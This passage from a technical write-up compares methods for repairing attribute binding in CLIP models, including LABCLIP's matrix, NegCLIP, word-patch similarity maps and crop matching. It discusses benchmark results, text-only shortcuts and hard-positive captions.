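| Matrix, no swapped captions | 64% | 59% | 32% | 69% |

The matrix trained on COCO achieves nearly all of NegCLIP's gains, so those gains didn't require new information in the embeddings. It is tempting to conclude that the matrix restored binding here too, as it did for rendered scenes. However, a matrix can also learn to prefer some captions without using the image (worked here). Let $\mu$ be the average image embedding and $w$ any direction in text space. Adding $\mu w^\top$ to the matrix adds this amount to the score:

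$$x\cdot(\mu w^\top)\,t=(x\cdot\mu)(w\cdot t)$$

CLIP's image embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so $x\cdot\mu$ is positive and similar for all images. The extra score therefore depends almost entirely on the caption. If $w$ separates natural captions from shuffled ones, the matrix can give shuffled captions lower scores for any picture. Training on photographs rewards this because the shuffled captions are always wrong. This doesn't work in the rendered scenes, where the swapped caption for one picture is usually the right caption for another.

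The last row of the table fits this explanation. Without swapped captions in training, the matrix gains almost nothing on ARO and gets worse at choosing the original word order. On SugarCrepe, whose makers removed much of the advantage of text-only shortcuts, it still gains 7 of the 12 points it gains with swapped captions. SugarCrepe uses COCO photographs, so part of that gain may come from adapting to COCO's images and caption style. The extra 5 points from swapped captions are better evidence of binding, but they are far smaller than the gains on rendered scenes, perhaps partly because photographs contain too many combinations for a matrix to align one by one.

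The repair also lowers zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where each image belongs to one of 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 56% to 46% after training on COCO and to 51% after training on CC3M, while NegCLIP scored 53%. The image embeddings are unchanged, so probes trained on them do as well as before, but the match between images and class names is worse. One matrix has to both make the repair and preserve the old matches, and its training rewarded preserving them only as far as the captions happened to require.

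Learning to align attributes did not improve LABCLIP's handling of spatial relations. On What'sUp, which tests where objects are, it scored 31%, the same as CLIP. Training the matrix on half of that dataset with spatial hard negatives raised the score on the other half to 54%. A matrix can therefore also recover some information about position, but it needs separate training to do so.

### Maps of words and patches

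LABCLIP's results on rendered scenes contradict Kang and colleagues' prediction that no re-projection of CLIP's embeddings could fix binding. Kang and colleagues' own repair instead changes how the score is computed. It keeps CLIP's vectors for all word pieces and image patches and computes the cosine similarity of every word piece with every patch, giving a map with 30 rows for the text and 197 columns for the image. Words such as "above" and "not" have no visible counterpart, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns, one for each meaning. A small convolutional network then detects local patterns in the map, as in an image, and outputs a single score.

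The network trained on about 20,000 examples, including scenes with swapped attributes. These are the results of the version trained on COCO, next to the CLIP model it is built on:

| Test | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Similarity maps | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Fruit and vegetable colours | 63.1% | 95.7% | 50% |
| ARO attributes | 61.8% | 68.1% | 50% |
| What'sUp | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |

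The 39.9% on CLEVR-bind is above chance, but an additive score can be as high as 50% on this kind of test, so the result isn't clear evidence of binding. The improvement on fruit could come partly from knowledge of the fruits' usual colours. On SugarCrepe's object swaps, a version of the method that used a language model to simplify the captions scored 63.8%, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

To support their claim about CLIP's geometry, Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on their synthetic data and trained a small network to score pairs of finished embeddings. Both scored about 25% on What'sUp, no better than guessing. But their own method scored only 29% when they replaced its successful convolutional network with a small transformer that received the same maps. A scorer can evidently fail even when its input contains the information, so the failures with finished embeddings don't show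 that the information is missing.

The maps also make CLIP worse at naming things. Accuracy on Flowers102, a dataset of 102 flower species, fell from 67.7% to 43.7% with the COCO version and to 52.9% with the synthetic one.

### Matching phrases to regions

The crop-and-phrase matching of Miranda and colleagues, described earlier, needs no training. It uses 270 crops per picture and averages the scores for the phrases and the whole caption. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) had already proposed this approach and found that the crops were essential to the gains.

 

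The gains on CLEVR scenes with one property swapped were large but uneven. With the strongest model tested, the giant version of SigLIP 2, the share of pairs matched correctly in both directions rose from 6% to 96% for colours and from 2% to 92% for materials. It reached only 18% for sizes and 20% for quantities, close to the 17% expected from random scores. The method may fail on sizes because it enlarges every crop to the model's full input size, which can make a small cube and a large cube look the same (worked here).

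Colour and material are visible within a single crop, so matching them requires no binding. Other researchers have built the comparison of parts into the model. Object-centric binding (Assouel et al., 2025) matches the objects in a caption with separate object vectors from the image. *BindCLIP* also focuses on how CLIP scores a caption against an image.

### Other pictures

Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Miranda and colleagues compared several repairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 on three sets of swaps. SugarCrepe asks only for the right caption. BiVLC, which also uses COCO photographs, adds a picture for the wrong caption and requires correct choices in both directions, as do the CLEVR scenes. The two transformers in the table use frozen encoders, and all the repairs trained on COCO:

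| | SugarCrepe | BiVLC | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.3% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 68.9% | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| NegCLIP | 76.6% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Transformer on finished embeddings | 63.5% | 11.4% | 1.2% |
| Transformer on patch and word vectors | 76.3% | 24.0% | 15.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

NegCLIP gains 13 points on SugarCrepe but only 5 on BiVLC, where it scores barely above chance and below the model fine-tuned without hard negatives. NegCLIP improved much more at choosing between captions than at matching them to the right pictures. On CLEVR, it is hardly better than the original CLIP.

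CLIP can learn to solve swaps in CLEVR. Koishigarina and colleagues fine-tuned it on such scenes and reached 100% on their caption-choice test. But training on photographs doesn't transfer to rendered shapes. The transformer with access to patch and word vectors transfers best, but its CLEVR score is no better than chance, and more hard negatives didn't help. Training it on a version of COCO with generated wrong captions and images raised its BiVLC score to 39.0% but lowered its CLEVR score to 13.2%.

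It would be useful to train LABCLIP's matrix on COCO and test it on CLEVR. If the matrix still worked, that would mean the two encoders' directions for binding differ in a consistent way across very different pictures. Otherwise, each kind of picture, or even each combination, may need its own alignment.

### Other wordings

Rewording a caption can leave its meaning unchanged. For example, "a blue sphere and a red cube" describes the same picture as "a red cube and a blue sphere". Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues call such a rewording a hard positive. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), they found that models fine-tuned on hard negatives, which teach them to reject altered captions, tend to reject hard positives too. This casts doubt on how well these models understand captions.

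NegCLIP's training method encourages this error (worked here). It treats every altered caption as wrong, so the model never has to distinguish changes that make a caption false from changes that don't. Some altered captions are still correct. For example, the program may swap two noun phrases of at least three words each, which turns "a red cube and a blue sphere" into "a blue sphere and a red cube", and training then lowers the score of a true caption.

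Word-swap tests can't detect this problem because they include only one correct caption per picture. Adding a correct rewording would make them stricter. A model that binds colors to shapes should score both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue sphere and a red cube" above "a blue cube and a red sphere". A model that scores the original caption higher only because of its wording would pass the usual test but could fail this one.
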